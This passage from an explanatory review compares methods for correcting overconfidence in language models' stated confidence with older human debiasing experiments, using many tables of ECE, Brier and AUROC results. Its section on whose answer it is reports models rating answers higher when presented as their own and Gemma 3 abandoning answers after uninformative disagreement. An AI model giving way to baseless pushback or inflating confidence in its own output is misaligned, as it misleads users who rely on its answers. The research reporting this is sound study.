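| Number written | On 0–100 | On 20–100 | On 40–100 | On 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95 | 95% | 94% | 92% | 88% |
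| 90 | 90% | 88% | 83% | 75% |
| 70 | 70% | 63% | 50% | 25% |

Rescaling can change a model's ECE even when the model writes the same numbers as before. Suppose a model writes 90 for every answer and is right 80% of the time. On the usual scale, it is overconfident by 10 points. If it ignores the new minimum of 60 and keeps writing 90, rescaling converts each 90 to 75. The model is then underconfident by 5 points, and its ECE improves from 0.10 to 0.05. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same conversion turns perfect calibration into an ECE of 0.15.

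The formula also assumes that "no confidence at all" means a 0% chance of being right. But a model might reasonably give its lowest score to a pure guess, which is right 25% of the time on a question with four options. Defining the score as the probability that the answer is correct avoids this ambiguity, and in Yang, Tsai and Yamada's study that wording helped the small models most. However, if the definition includes a number, the model can copy it, as may have happened with the 25 in ConfidenceBench's prompt.

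### Does the model's judgment change, or only its wording?

A confidence instruction might change how a model assesses its answers, or it might only change the number or phrase the model uses to report the same assessment. Either could lower mean confidence or improve ECE. As with exemplars, a better AUROC is stronger evidence that the assessment itself has changed.

On this test, the very cautious prompt mostly changed GPT-3.5's wording. On five of the seven question sets, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.037 despite the large drop in confidence. The average gain came mainly from business ethics, where AUROC rose by 0.116, and object counting, where it rose by 0.286 from almost exactly chance. On the counting questions, the model's confidence scores separated strong answers from weak ones much better than they had under the plain prompt. This doesn't prove that the model reassessed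 its answers. It may have had the same information under the plain prompt but given nearly every answer the same high score.

An instruction to be calibrated would be a better test than an instruction to be cautious, because a model that follows it properly should lower its confidence on hard questions and raise it on easy ones where it is underconfident. In the closest experiment, a small one, Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster on academic questions. The role made a negligible difference to metacognitive efficiency.

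Questions with known probabilities, like those in LifeEval, would help too. If a model correctly reports 92% and a request for caution lowers this to 75%, the request has made the report less accurate. A request that improved judgment would lower only the reports that were too high.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also check whether an instruction changes more than the model's language. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in a model's internal activations controls how uncertain its language sounds. This feature correlates only moderately with the model's actual uncertainty about what to answer, so an instruction could change one without changing the other. Researchers could test for this by measuring both, with and without the instruction.

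## Does asking for reasons, alternatives or flaws lower overconfidence?

Confidence instructions tell the model what kind of confidence number to give. A user can instead leave the number open and ask the model to first list other possible answers, write out its reasoning or search for mistakes. This work may expose an error, but it may also produce arguments for the model's existing answer, which are then part of its input when it generates the number.

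Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer, and 70 answers are right. The table shows what might happen when a user asks the model to review its answers. In the second and third rows, the model lowers its confidence to 40% on 30 answers.

| Result of the review | Gap (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | +20 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
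| Faults 20 wrong answers and 10 right ones | +5 | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.76 |
| Faults 9 wrong answers and 21 right ones | +5 | 0.23 | 0.265 | 0.50 |
| Builds a case for every answer (98%) | +28 | 0.28 | 0.288 | 0.50 |

A review that flags 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones closes most of the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but ECE and the Brier score still get worse. Lower average confidence is therefore poor evidence that a review has found real errors.

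### Listing several guesses

Experiments in psychology had suggested that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Their prompt asks for one, two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. The table gives the ECE with one guess and with four.

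| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068, 0.054 | 0.234, 0.065 | 0.389, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024, 0.041 | 0.201, 0.056 | 0.350, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049, 0.075 | 0.265, 0.151 | 0.440, 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072, 0.072 | 0.204, 0.048 | 0.345, 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.071, 0.069 | 0.196, 0.105 | 0.386, 0.231 |

All five models improved on the two sets where they had been badly miscalibrated. On trivia, where there was little to correct, the two models that started with the lowest ECEs got worse.

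Listing guesses probably lowers confidence partly through arithmetic. The guesses share the same 100%, so giving probability to an alternative usually lowers the top guess's share, whether or not the alternative is plausible. Tian and colleagues also rescaled each method's numbers to fit the results as well as possible, which removes most of the benefit of writing lower numbers. In nine of the fifteen comparisons, four guesses had a better Brier score than a single guess after rescaling, and in six they had a worse one. Changes in accuracy could also have affected these scores, but the scores give little evidence that listing guesses reliably helped the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

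Results on newer models are mixed. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested the same prompt with ten guesses on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for leading models. It also tested asking whether a single answer was correct and using the token probability of "Yes" as the confidence. Asking for ten guesses gave a lower ECE for GPT-4.1 (0.338 versus 0.547) but a higher one for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.535 versus 0.409). The number of guesses may not be the only cause of these differences, because the first method uses stated confidence and the second uses token probability.

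*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. Asking for five guesses, for step-by-step analysis or for a confidence at every step made little difference on average compared with a plain request. The paper attributes this to the models' training, which leads them to work through a problem whether or not the prompt asks them to.

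### Facts, steps and a second look

Fact-and-Reflection is a prompt that separates recalling facts from reasoning about them. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a question about what Jamaican people speak. The model first lists relevant facts, such as that Jamaicans typically speak English and that Jamaican Creole is common, and names sources for them. It then reasons from these facts before answering. Listing several facts is meant to keep the model from basing its whole answer on the first one it recalls.

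Zhao and colleagues report that the prompt lowered GPT-3's ECE by 23.5%, but they measured confidence from token probabilities. They left stated confidence out of their main results because it was the worst calibrated of the three measures they tried. They also found that the other reasoning prompts they examined widened the gap between GPT-3's average confidence and its accuracy. They suspect that a phrase such as "from the steps we can conclude that" raises the model's confidence in whatever follows.

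Fang and colleagues compared REHEARSE, their quiz-record method, with other methods, including a version of Fact-and-Reflection that uses stated confidence. With this version, average ECE fell for Llama 3.1 8B and rose for gpt-oss-20B, but the prompt also changed how many questions some models got right. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level and its confidence stays the same, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.01. The table uses this to separate the part of the change in ECE due to accuracy from the rest.

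| Model | Accuracy without and with | ECE without and with | Change due to accuracy | Change due to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4%, 51.9% | 0.534, 0.292 | −0.125 | −0.117 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.0%, 66.3% | 0.452, 0.293 | −0.143 | −0.016 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.3%, 75.3% | 0.159, 0.194 | 0 | +0.035 |
| o3-mini | 87.1%, 86.3% | 0.101, 0.106 | +0.008 | −0.003 |

Better answers accounted for about half of Llama's improvement and nearly all of Gemma's. On grade-school math, Gemma's accuracy rose by 26 points and its ECE fell by 0.26, which implies that its mean confidence stayed at about 99%. Llama became less confident. On trivia, its accuracy didn't change, but its ECE fell from 0.199 to 0.089 and its AUROC rose from 0.650 to 0.750, so there the prompt seems to have improved its judgment of its own answers.

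The same calculation gives gpt-oss-20B a mean confidence on trivia of about 89% with the plain prompt, 92% with the instruction to think step by step, and 93% with Fact-and-Reflection. Both methods changed accuracy by less than two points. This model already reasons before it answers, so the extra text may have added more support for its answers without correcting many of them.

Fang and colleagues also report results for a method they call Top-K. Unlike Tian and colleagues' list of guesses, Top-K asks the same question five times and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence. It raised gpt-oss-20B's ECE to 0.189, but accuracy fell by five points, which is more than enough to explain the increase.

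Fang and colleagues got better results by asking the model, after it had answered, whether its answer was correct and how confident it was in that verdict. Average ECE fell for all four models, to 0.277 for Llama, 0.357 for Gemma, 0.147 for gpt-oss-20B and 0.092 for o3-mini. Accuracy barely changed, and all four Brier scores improved. For gpt-oss-20B, AUROC also rose, from 0.721 to 0.780.

These averages include one case where calibration got worse and one where it improved greatly. The second question raised Llama's ECE from 0.199 to 0.237 on trivia but cut it from 0.833 to 0.220 on math, where Llama got only 13% of the questions right. AUROC on math was only 0.568, so Llama had become much less confident overall, but its confidence still barely separated its few correct answers from its wrong ones.

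### Longer reasoning and self-review

Many reasoning models let users set how long they think. Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high settings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On difficult science questions, moving from low to high raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. If these are percentage points, they imply that stated confidence also rose by about five points, which was less than the gain in accuracy. On SimpleQA, where a model mostly either knows the fact or doesn't, longer thinking improved accuracy only slightly and made ECE worse.

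The researchers then looked only at questions the models got wrong at every setting. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals mean confidence. This rose by seven points for o3-mini and two points for Claude between the low and high settings, so longer thinking made the models more confident in answers it failed to fix. But confidence in correct answers may have risen by as much, so this result doesn't show that discrimination got worse.

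In another test, a model reviewed its own reasoning. A fresh session received the question and the first session's reasoning and answer, and had to estimate the chance that the answer was right without proposing a new one. One prompt neutrally asked the model to reason about its uncertainty. A more critical prompt told it to look for flaws, and the most critical version also left out the first session's stated confidence.

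The neutral review slightly raised average ECE over the three difficult question sets. Searching for flaws lowered it, most clearly on SimpleQA, although the most critical version slightly raised ECE on an easier set. Reviews made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 less overconfident but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. The share of Claude's confidence scores between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, and the share in almost every range below 80% fell.

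Claude was the best calibrated model before the review, so it had the least to gain. Correcting a model that needs little correction usually does harm by lowering its confidence too far, but Claude's confidence went up. Perhaps it took the coherence of an argument as evidence for the answer. Mei and colleagues can only suggest that some undisclosed detail of the model is responsible. These models are nearly two years old, and current ones may respond differently.

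### Searching for bugs

When the answer is a piece of software, a reviewer looking for flaws can also examine the rest of the program. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each patch (the proposed change to the code) and estimated the chance that it worked. This reviewer could explore the program but not run it. One prompt asked for an ordinary review, while the other told the agent that its job was to find problems. In each pair below, the ordinary review comes first.

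| Model and success rate | Gap (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex, 35% | +39, +26 | 0.42, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.31 | 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | +55, +40 | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.65, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | +34, +20 | 0.37, 0.24 | 0.36, 0.26 | 0.55, 0.64 |

In one case, a patch added a missing identifier to a list of data that a library website fetches. The patch failed, but the ordinary reviewer had found it sensible and given it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still drop the identifier from its output.

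Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the reviewers generally found real bugs or just became less confident about every patch. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence by almost the same amount on patches that worked (11 points) as on patches that failed (12 points). Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Those two models seem to have found some real faults, but there were so few working patches that the differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

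Even after the bug search, all three models had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Success rates were so low that nearly any cut in confidence would have helped. By the rule for uniform cuts, GPT-5.2 Codex's reduction of about 12 points would do harm in a setting where the model was overconfident by less than six points. The bug search also cost more than an ordinary review, averaging $0.52 per patch against $0.23.

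In the same study, Claude's estimates became too low when a second agent watched the work in progress. The average estimated chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below the actual success rate of 27%. The estimates fell more on tasks that went on to succeed (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so the drop didn't help distinguish failures from successes.

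Reading a finished patch can reassure a reviewer too much. On a task in a web browser, an agent that saw only the task description and existing code estimated a 45% chance of success, because it expected the exact name of a setting to be hard to find. A reviewer that saw a reasonable-looking patch estimated 82%, and the patch failed. This increase wasn't typical. On average, estimates made after seeing the patch were four points higher than those made before for GPT-5.2 Codex, but lower for the other two models.

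### Rating rival answers separately

When a model lists ten guesses in one reply, it can make their probabilities add up to 100% even if it has no information about which is right. In DINCO, a method from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, the model rates each guess in a separate conversation, so it can't adjust its numbers to fit the others. If it gives a 60% probability that an actor was born in 1980 and a 60% probability that he was born in 1990, at least one number is too high.

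They call the cause suggestibility, meaning that a model that knows little about a topic tends to accept whatever claim the prompt presents. To correct for this, they divide the confidence in the answer by the total:

normalized confidence = confidence in the answer / total confidence in the answer and its rivals

For the actor, 60% becomes 0.6/1.2, or 50%. If the total is below 1, the original number doesn't change, because the list may have missed an answer to which the model would assign a high probability.

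The correction can be large. For example, GPT-4.1 answered "2" when asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. The correct answer is 3. When asked about every whole number from 1 to 10 separately, the model gave 100% confidence to eight of them and 80% to the other two. These add up to 9.56 after small adjustments, and dividing by that total reduces the confidence in "2" from 100% to 10%.

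Suggestibility would explain overconfidence only if it were stronger on questions the model gets wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. They used ten candidate answers per question and measured confidence in each by the token probability of "Yes". The total confidence across the ten candidates had a higher mean and median for questions the model had answered incorrectly. A high total is therefore a sign that the model's answer may be wrong, although the total was also often above 1 when the answer was correct.

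The rival answers have to be real alternatives. If the model gives 90% to an answer and 90% to a rewording of it, dividing by the total cuts its confidence in the answer to 50%, even though the two agree. DINCO uses a separate small language model to give less weight to candidates that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer. Without this step, the ECE of the normalized confidence on the trivia questions rose from 0.171 to 0.358, worse than the 0.240 of the uncorrected confidence, probably because normalization lowered confidence too far.

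Dividing by a total of at least 1 never raises confidence, so this step can't help an underconfident model. The full method averages the result with the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. On SimpleQA, this method had an ECE of 0.089 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.547 for the token probability of "Yes".

That version needs token probabilities. A text-only version had an ECE of 0.161 for GPT-4.1, still well below the 0.338 from ten guesses in one reply. But its AUROC was 0.605, slightly below the 0.632 from the ten guesses, and its Brier score was 0.251, about the same as always answering 50%. For a user with only a chat window, DINCO mainly corrects the level of confidence, and it takes about ten requests per question and some arithmetic.

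### Whose answer is it?

DINCO's separate questions also change who appears to have proposed the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects a chat model's confidence. They placed the same multiple-choice answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn of a conversation, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

Across six open-weight models, confidence, stated as a percentage, averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the model's own turn. The difference was 27 points when the models used a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers. The researchers call this ownership bias. When the models gave percentages, it ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model. GPT-5.2 also showed a difference of 11 points.

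The researchers put each of the four options into the model's turn in succession, so the model hadn't chosen its "own" answers and three quarters of them were wrong. Almost anything that lowered confidence would therefore have improved calibration. The wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. In tests without answer options, which are closer to ordinary use, the model's stated percentages were still 8 to 17 points higher on average for answers in its own turn, and ECE was 0.06 to 0.15 higher. These tests covered math problems, common misconceptions and open-ended academic questions.

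The practical advice is to paste the model's answer into a new conversation as if a user had written it, and ask for a confidence there. This should help if the model is overconfident, but would probably worsen the calibration of an underconfident one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that right and wrong answers got similar confidence scores in both versions, so the method seems to lower the scores without making them much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

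Whether a model wrote an answer may matter less when the answer is no longer marked as the model's own turn. In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had models review one another's patches. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The patches differed in quality, which could explain part of both results.

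An objection from someone else has a different effect from an answer supplied by someone else. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy, such as 70%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could choose whether it agreed or disagreed. They could also hide a model's own first answer from it, which isn't possible with people, who remember what they said.

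Bayes' rule gives the amount by which advice should change a model's confidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the model is right fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or 1.71, so its confidence should fall to 63%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B reacted to disagreement about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. In this example, that would lower its confidence to 37% and make it switch answers. It reacted to agreement only about 10% more strongly than it should have.

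The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first choice was from the Bayesian value, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

The model became underconfident after criticism only when it couldn't see its own answer. Seeing the answer raised its confidence so much that it remained slightly overconfident even after an objection. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted this boost, disagreement still affected the model's confidence about twice as much as it should have. In an ordinary chat, where the first answer stays visible, the two errors partly cancel.

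The boost occurred because the visible answer was presented as Gemma's own. Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 33% when that answer was hidden. The difference disappeared when Gemma was told that the visible answer came from another model.

Gemma also changed its answers in response to uninformative disagreement. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should have no effect. But with its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time when its initial confidence was below 77%. A user who replies "I think that's wrong" to test an answer may therefore learn more about how sensitive the model is to disagreement than about the answer. The experiment measured confidence from rescaled token probabilities, and the adviser gave no reasons, so stated confidence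 might respond differently, especially to an objection that contains an argument.

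## When have attempts to correct overconfidence backfired in people?

Psychologists tried many of these methods on people decades before anyone tried them on language models. Most attempts helped or changed nothing. Fewer made people's judgment worse, and the best-known case involves hindsight rather than confidence in an answer.

### Reasons for and against an answer

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports two experiments. In the first, 73 paid volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an option and stated a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. After ten such questions, they answered ten more, but first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option.

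In the second experiment, 200 new volunteers answered 30 questions without giving reasons. For another 30, they chose an answer and then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. The table compares the two sets of questions.

| Reasons required | People analyzed | Confidence without and with | Accuracy without and with | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, before answering | 68 | 72.0%, 69.7% | 62.9%, 66.9% | +9.1, +2.8 |
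| One supporting | 66 | 72.2%, 71.6% | 62.4%, 62.2% | +9.8, +9.4 |
| One contradicting | 55 | 71.3%, 70.4% | 63.8%, 65.3% | +7.4, +5.2 |
| One of each | 68 | 71.2%, 70.3% | 64.5%, 64.6% | +6.7, +5.7 |

Listing all the reasons removed most of the overconfidence and improved the Brier score from 0.246 to 0.209. Nearly two thirds of the reduction in overconfidence came from better answers, although the rise in accuracy wasn't statistically significant on its own. The volunteers always did the ordinary questions first, so practice might have helped them, but a check in the second experiment found no sign of this.

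Writing one supporting reason changed almost nothing. Koriat and colleagues suggest that people already think of such reasons when they judge an answer. This null result differs from the cases where extra reasoning made a language model more confident.

Writing one contradicting reason improved calibration significantly, but the reduction in the overconfidence gap was small enough to be due to chance. The calibration score, a squared measure of the distance between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.015 to 0.009 in this group. It fell by the same amount, from 0.012 to 0.006, among people who wrote one reason of each kind, though that change was not significant. The second result is usually counted as a failure, but it is thin evidence that a supporting reason cancels the benefit of a contradicting one, though a follow-up with 44 people, who wrote a reason for each option before choosing,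 found no improvement.

People also find it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 people asked for contradicting reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones, and the researchers left those 11 people out of the main analysis. The improvement in calibration was still significant when they were included.

Asking people to consider the opposite has also reduced other biases. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested the method on how people evaluate new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. It reduced bias in both experiments, while an instruction to be unbiased did not. These experiments measured bias in handling evidence, so they don't show how much the method would lower a stated probability.

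Asking people to consider why they might be wrong has also failed to improve calibration outside the laboratory. Goodman-Delahunty (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, studied lawyers who set goals for their cases and estimated their chances of achieving them. Some also wrote down reasons why they might fall short, but their estimates were no better calibrated than the others'.

### Considering what is missing

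People can also be overconfident because they overlook what they don't know. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) first tested for this link by asking 134 students to list the reasons for their confidence in three answers and later rate, from 1 to 7, how far each reason concerned something unknown. Each extra point on this scale went with about four points less overconfidence. The balance of reasons for and against the chosen answer didn't predict overconfidence. The causation behind the link with unknowns could run the other way, because people who already feel unsure may be more likely to mention what they don't know.

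In the next study, 254 participants from a university pool answered eight questions with four options each. One group wrote two reasons in favor of options they had rejected. Another wrote two missing facts that would help them decide. For a question about which car has the largest engine, a missing fact might be whether one of the models is a sedan or an SUV.

| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
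|---|---|---|---|
| No extra task | 61.1% | 37.6% | +23.5 |
| Reasons for rejected options | 61.4% | 44.2% | +17.2 |
| Missing facts | 56.8% | 41.3% | +15.5 |

Thinking about rejected options narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only because people gave better answers, not because they became less confident. The narrowing fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Thinking about missing facts lowered confidence by about four points. The rest of that group's improvement came from slightly higher accuracy, which may have been due to chance.

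The researchers repeated the comparison with 250 adults and questions drawn at random from a large database. Everyone answered ten questions without an extra task and then ten with one of the two tasks. Listing missing facts lowered confidence from 67.8% to 62.8% and cut overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Listing reasons for the rejected option cut overconfidence only from 4.5 points to 3.4, which wasn't statistically significant. The difference between the two methods wasn't significant either (p = 0.16), so the study doesn't establish that one works better.

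The paper also claims that considering unknowns lowers confidence only where it is too high. On topics where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in foods, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 15.3 points to 6.8. On topics where they were well calibrated or underconfident, it went from −2.6 to −3.9. Cutting confidence by five points on every topic would have produced gaps of about 10 and −8.

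This would be valuable because it would avoid the harm that a uniform cut does on easy questions. But the difference between the two kinds of subject was only marginally significant (p = 0.063), and the estimate for the second kind is imprecise enough to be consistent with a six-point increase in underconfidence. The figures also measure the gap, not confidence itself, so chance differences in accuracy between the two sets of ten questions could have contributed.

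### Asking for too many alternatives

Researchers in these studies asked people for one or two reasons, or for as many as they could think of. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, set a target number of reasons that was hard to reach. They were studying hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning how it turned out.

Students read an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had, and some weren't told the outcome. Those told an outcome then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the first experiment, with 56 students, they estimated the probability that the other side would have won. In the second, with 79, they estimated the chance they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the result. The table puts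 both estimates on the same scale.

| What the students did | Probability of the reported outcome, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Read no outcome | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Read the outcome, no list | – | 58.2% |
| Read the outcome, asked for two alternatives | 55.3% | 54.3% |
| Read the outcome, asked for ten alternatives | 75.9% | 68.0% |

In the second experiment, knowing the outcome raised the estimate by about 10 points. Among students who tried to list ten alternative outcomes, the increase doubled to about 20 points. They showed the strongest hindsight bias, so the exercise made the bias worse. On average, they listed about seven alternatives in the first experiment and nine in the second, and they found the task much harder than the students who needed only two.

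A short list did no harm, but the evidence that it helped is weak. In the second experiment, the estimate after listing two alternatives fell between those of students who knew the outcome and students who didn't, and did not differ significantly from either.

The study also tests overconfidence only indirectly. Nobody knows the true probability that the British would win, so the researchers could only compare students who knew the outcome with students who didn't. And the students weren't judging whether their own answers were right. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) later extended the idea to predictions of success, which are closer to overconfidence. They propose that thinking of 12 ways to fail has the same effect as thinking of three ways to succeed. If so, someone who listed a dozen flaws in a plan could end up more confident in it.

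The hindsight result has held up in further experiments, mostly by the same researchers. In two experiments in *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, the reported outcome seemed more likely after people had listed many alternatives, or had contracted their brow muscles while thinking of them. Listing many thoughts about the known outcome made it seem less likely. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 again increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was reversed. A different researcher compared short and long lists of reasons in *Belief perseverance* (2010), a pair of studies on why people hold on to their beliefs.

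These findings are consistent with the success of Koriat and colleagues' long lists. Their volunteers had to write down all the reasons they could find, but they had no quota and produced only about three per question. The risk seems to come from demanding more alternatives than people can easily supply.

### Feedback about calibration

Feedback about calibration is the human counterpart of a track record. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions. After each session, the researchers gave them graphs and scores of their performance and discussed these with them for five to ten minutes. Overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, and nearly all the learning came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result.

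The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The two experiments trained only 24 people in total, and Pulford and Colman (1997) point out in *Overconfidence* that the 12 people in the first were acquaintances of the experimenters. They add that training didn't improve the people who were already well calibrated.

In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions. Feedback about calibration improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but it didn't improve discrimination. Feedback about discrimination improved neither. When Fang and colleagues gave quiz records to language models, the two stronger models likewise improved in calibration but not in discrimination.

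Other attempts failed to reduce overconfidence but did not increase it. Sharp, Cutler and Penrod gave people a detailed statistical breakdown of their results on a similar test taken a week earlier, and Pulford and Colman report that this had no significant effect on overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes (2005) found that neither correct answers nor calibration feedback reduced overconfidence in their first two experiments. An enhanced form of calibration feedback did reduce it in a third experiment, and also made people rely more on an equation that could improve their judgments.

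### Right answers and practice

Simply telling people whether each answer was right has had less predictable effects. In 1987 Arkes, Christensen, Lai and Blumer gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. They then told half the participants the correct answers, and everyone answered 30 more. Those who hadn't been told the answers were overconfident.

In later accounts, Pulford and Colman write that the others overcompensated and became underconfident, but Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe only "a slight trend toward underconfidence". A slight trend would still be an improvement on clear overconfidence, so by this account the deceptive questions didn't cause an overshoot.

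The same research team also found that, even without feedback, people who expected to discuss their answers with others took longer to answer and were significantly less overconfident.

Stone and Opel cite an experiment by Stankov and Crawford in which right-or-wrong feedback on a vocabulary test increased overconfidence instead of reducing it. The feedback probably raised people's confidence because, unlike those given the deceptive practice questions, they thought they were doing better than they had expected.

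Pulford and Colman tested feedback at three levels of difficulty. They read 20 Trivial Pursuit questions to each of 150 students and told half of the students the correct answer after each question. The feedback had no significant effect, but the averages over both groups show a large effect of difficulty.

| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 28.5% | 21.0% | +7.5 |
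| Medium | 48.0% | 57.5% | −9.5 |
| Easy | 67.6% | 79.0% | −11.4 |

The students were therefore not overconfident on two of the three sets. Under the rule for uniform cuts, making all these students five points less confident would have improved the Brier score by 0.005 on the hard questions and worsened it by 0.014 on the easy ones.

Calibration on the hard questions did improve in the later rounds, even without feedback, perhaps because the students could tell that they were struggling. In other studies, feedback has helped most on difficult tasks. Stone and Opel cite work by Petrusic and Baranski in which feedback improved calibration in a difficult setting but not in an easy one. In experiments on visual judgments, Baranski and Petrusic found that feedback after each trial improved discrimination when the task was difficult.

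Practice alone can raise or lower confidence. Pulford and Colman describe a study by Paese and Sniezek in which people repeatedly predicted the performance of professional baseball players without feedback. The participants grew more confident but no more accurate, so their overconfidence increased.

In *Comparing Objective and Subjective Learning Curves* (Koriat, Sheffer and Ma'ayan, 2002), people studied the same list of word pairs several times and predicted how well they would remember them. Their predictions were slightly too high in the first round but much too low from the second round on, with or without feedback and whatever the incentive for doing well. This is the clearest shift from overconfidence to underconfidence among the human experiments. However, the practice wasn't meant as a correction, and a prediction about remembering a word pair is different from confidence in an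 answer already given.

### Teaching the subject

Someone who knows more about a subject should make better judgments about it, but may also overestimate how much they have learned. Stone and Opel tested this with 84 undergraduates who knew little about art history. The students saw 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard and half easy, and estimated the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages.

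The researchers then divided the students into three groups. One group saw graphs of their own calibration and received advice, particularly to avoid unjustified extreme probabilities. Another heard a 30-minute lecture on the characteristics of each period and practiced on 20 slides. The third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides.

| Training and slides | Accuracy before and after | Gap before and after (points) | Brier score before and after |
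|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback, hard | 56%, 58% | +18.8, +10.6 | 0.293, 0.259 |
| Calibration feedback, easy | 73%, 75% | +4.2, −2.2 | 0.187, 0.176 |
| Art history lecture, hard | 57%, 71% | +17.6, +18.4 | 0.287, 0.233 |
| Art history lecture, easy | 74%, 81% | +4.1, +11.2 | 0.177, 0.152 |
| Neither, hard | 58%, 60% | +18.8, +16.8 | 0.286, 0.273 |
| Neither, easy | 75%, 79% | +4.9, +2.3 | 0.175, 0.153 |

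The lecture improved the students' accuracy and discrimination on both sets of slides, but their overconfidence on the easy slides nearly tripled.

The accuracies and gaps in the table imply that the lecture group's mean confidence rose by about 15 points on the hard slides and 14 on the easy ones. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides, nearly matching the rise in confidence, but by only 7 on the easy ones. The students' confidence seems to have risen by a similar amount regardless of how much the lecture helped them.

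Whether this counts as a failure depends on the measure. The lecture group's Brier score improved on both sets, so their probabilities were more useful after the lecture. But on the easy slides it improved by only 0.025, compared with 0.022 for the group that had learned nothing. The rise in overconfidence probably offset much of the lecture group's gain from knowing more. Stone and Opel's broader calibration score, which also covers errors other than overconfidence, didn't change significantly on either set.

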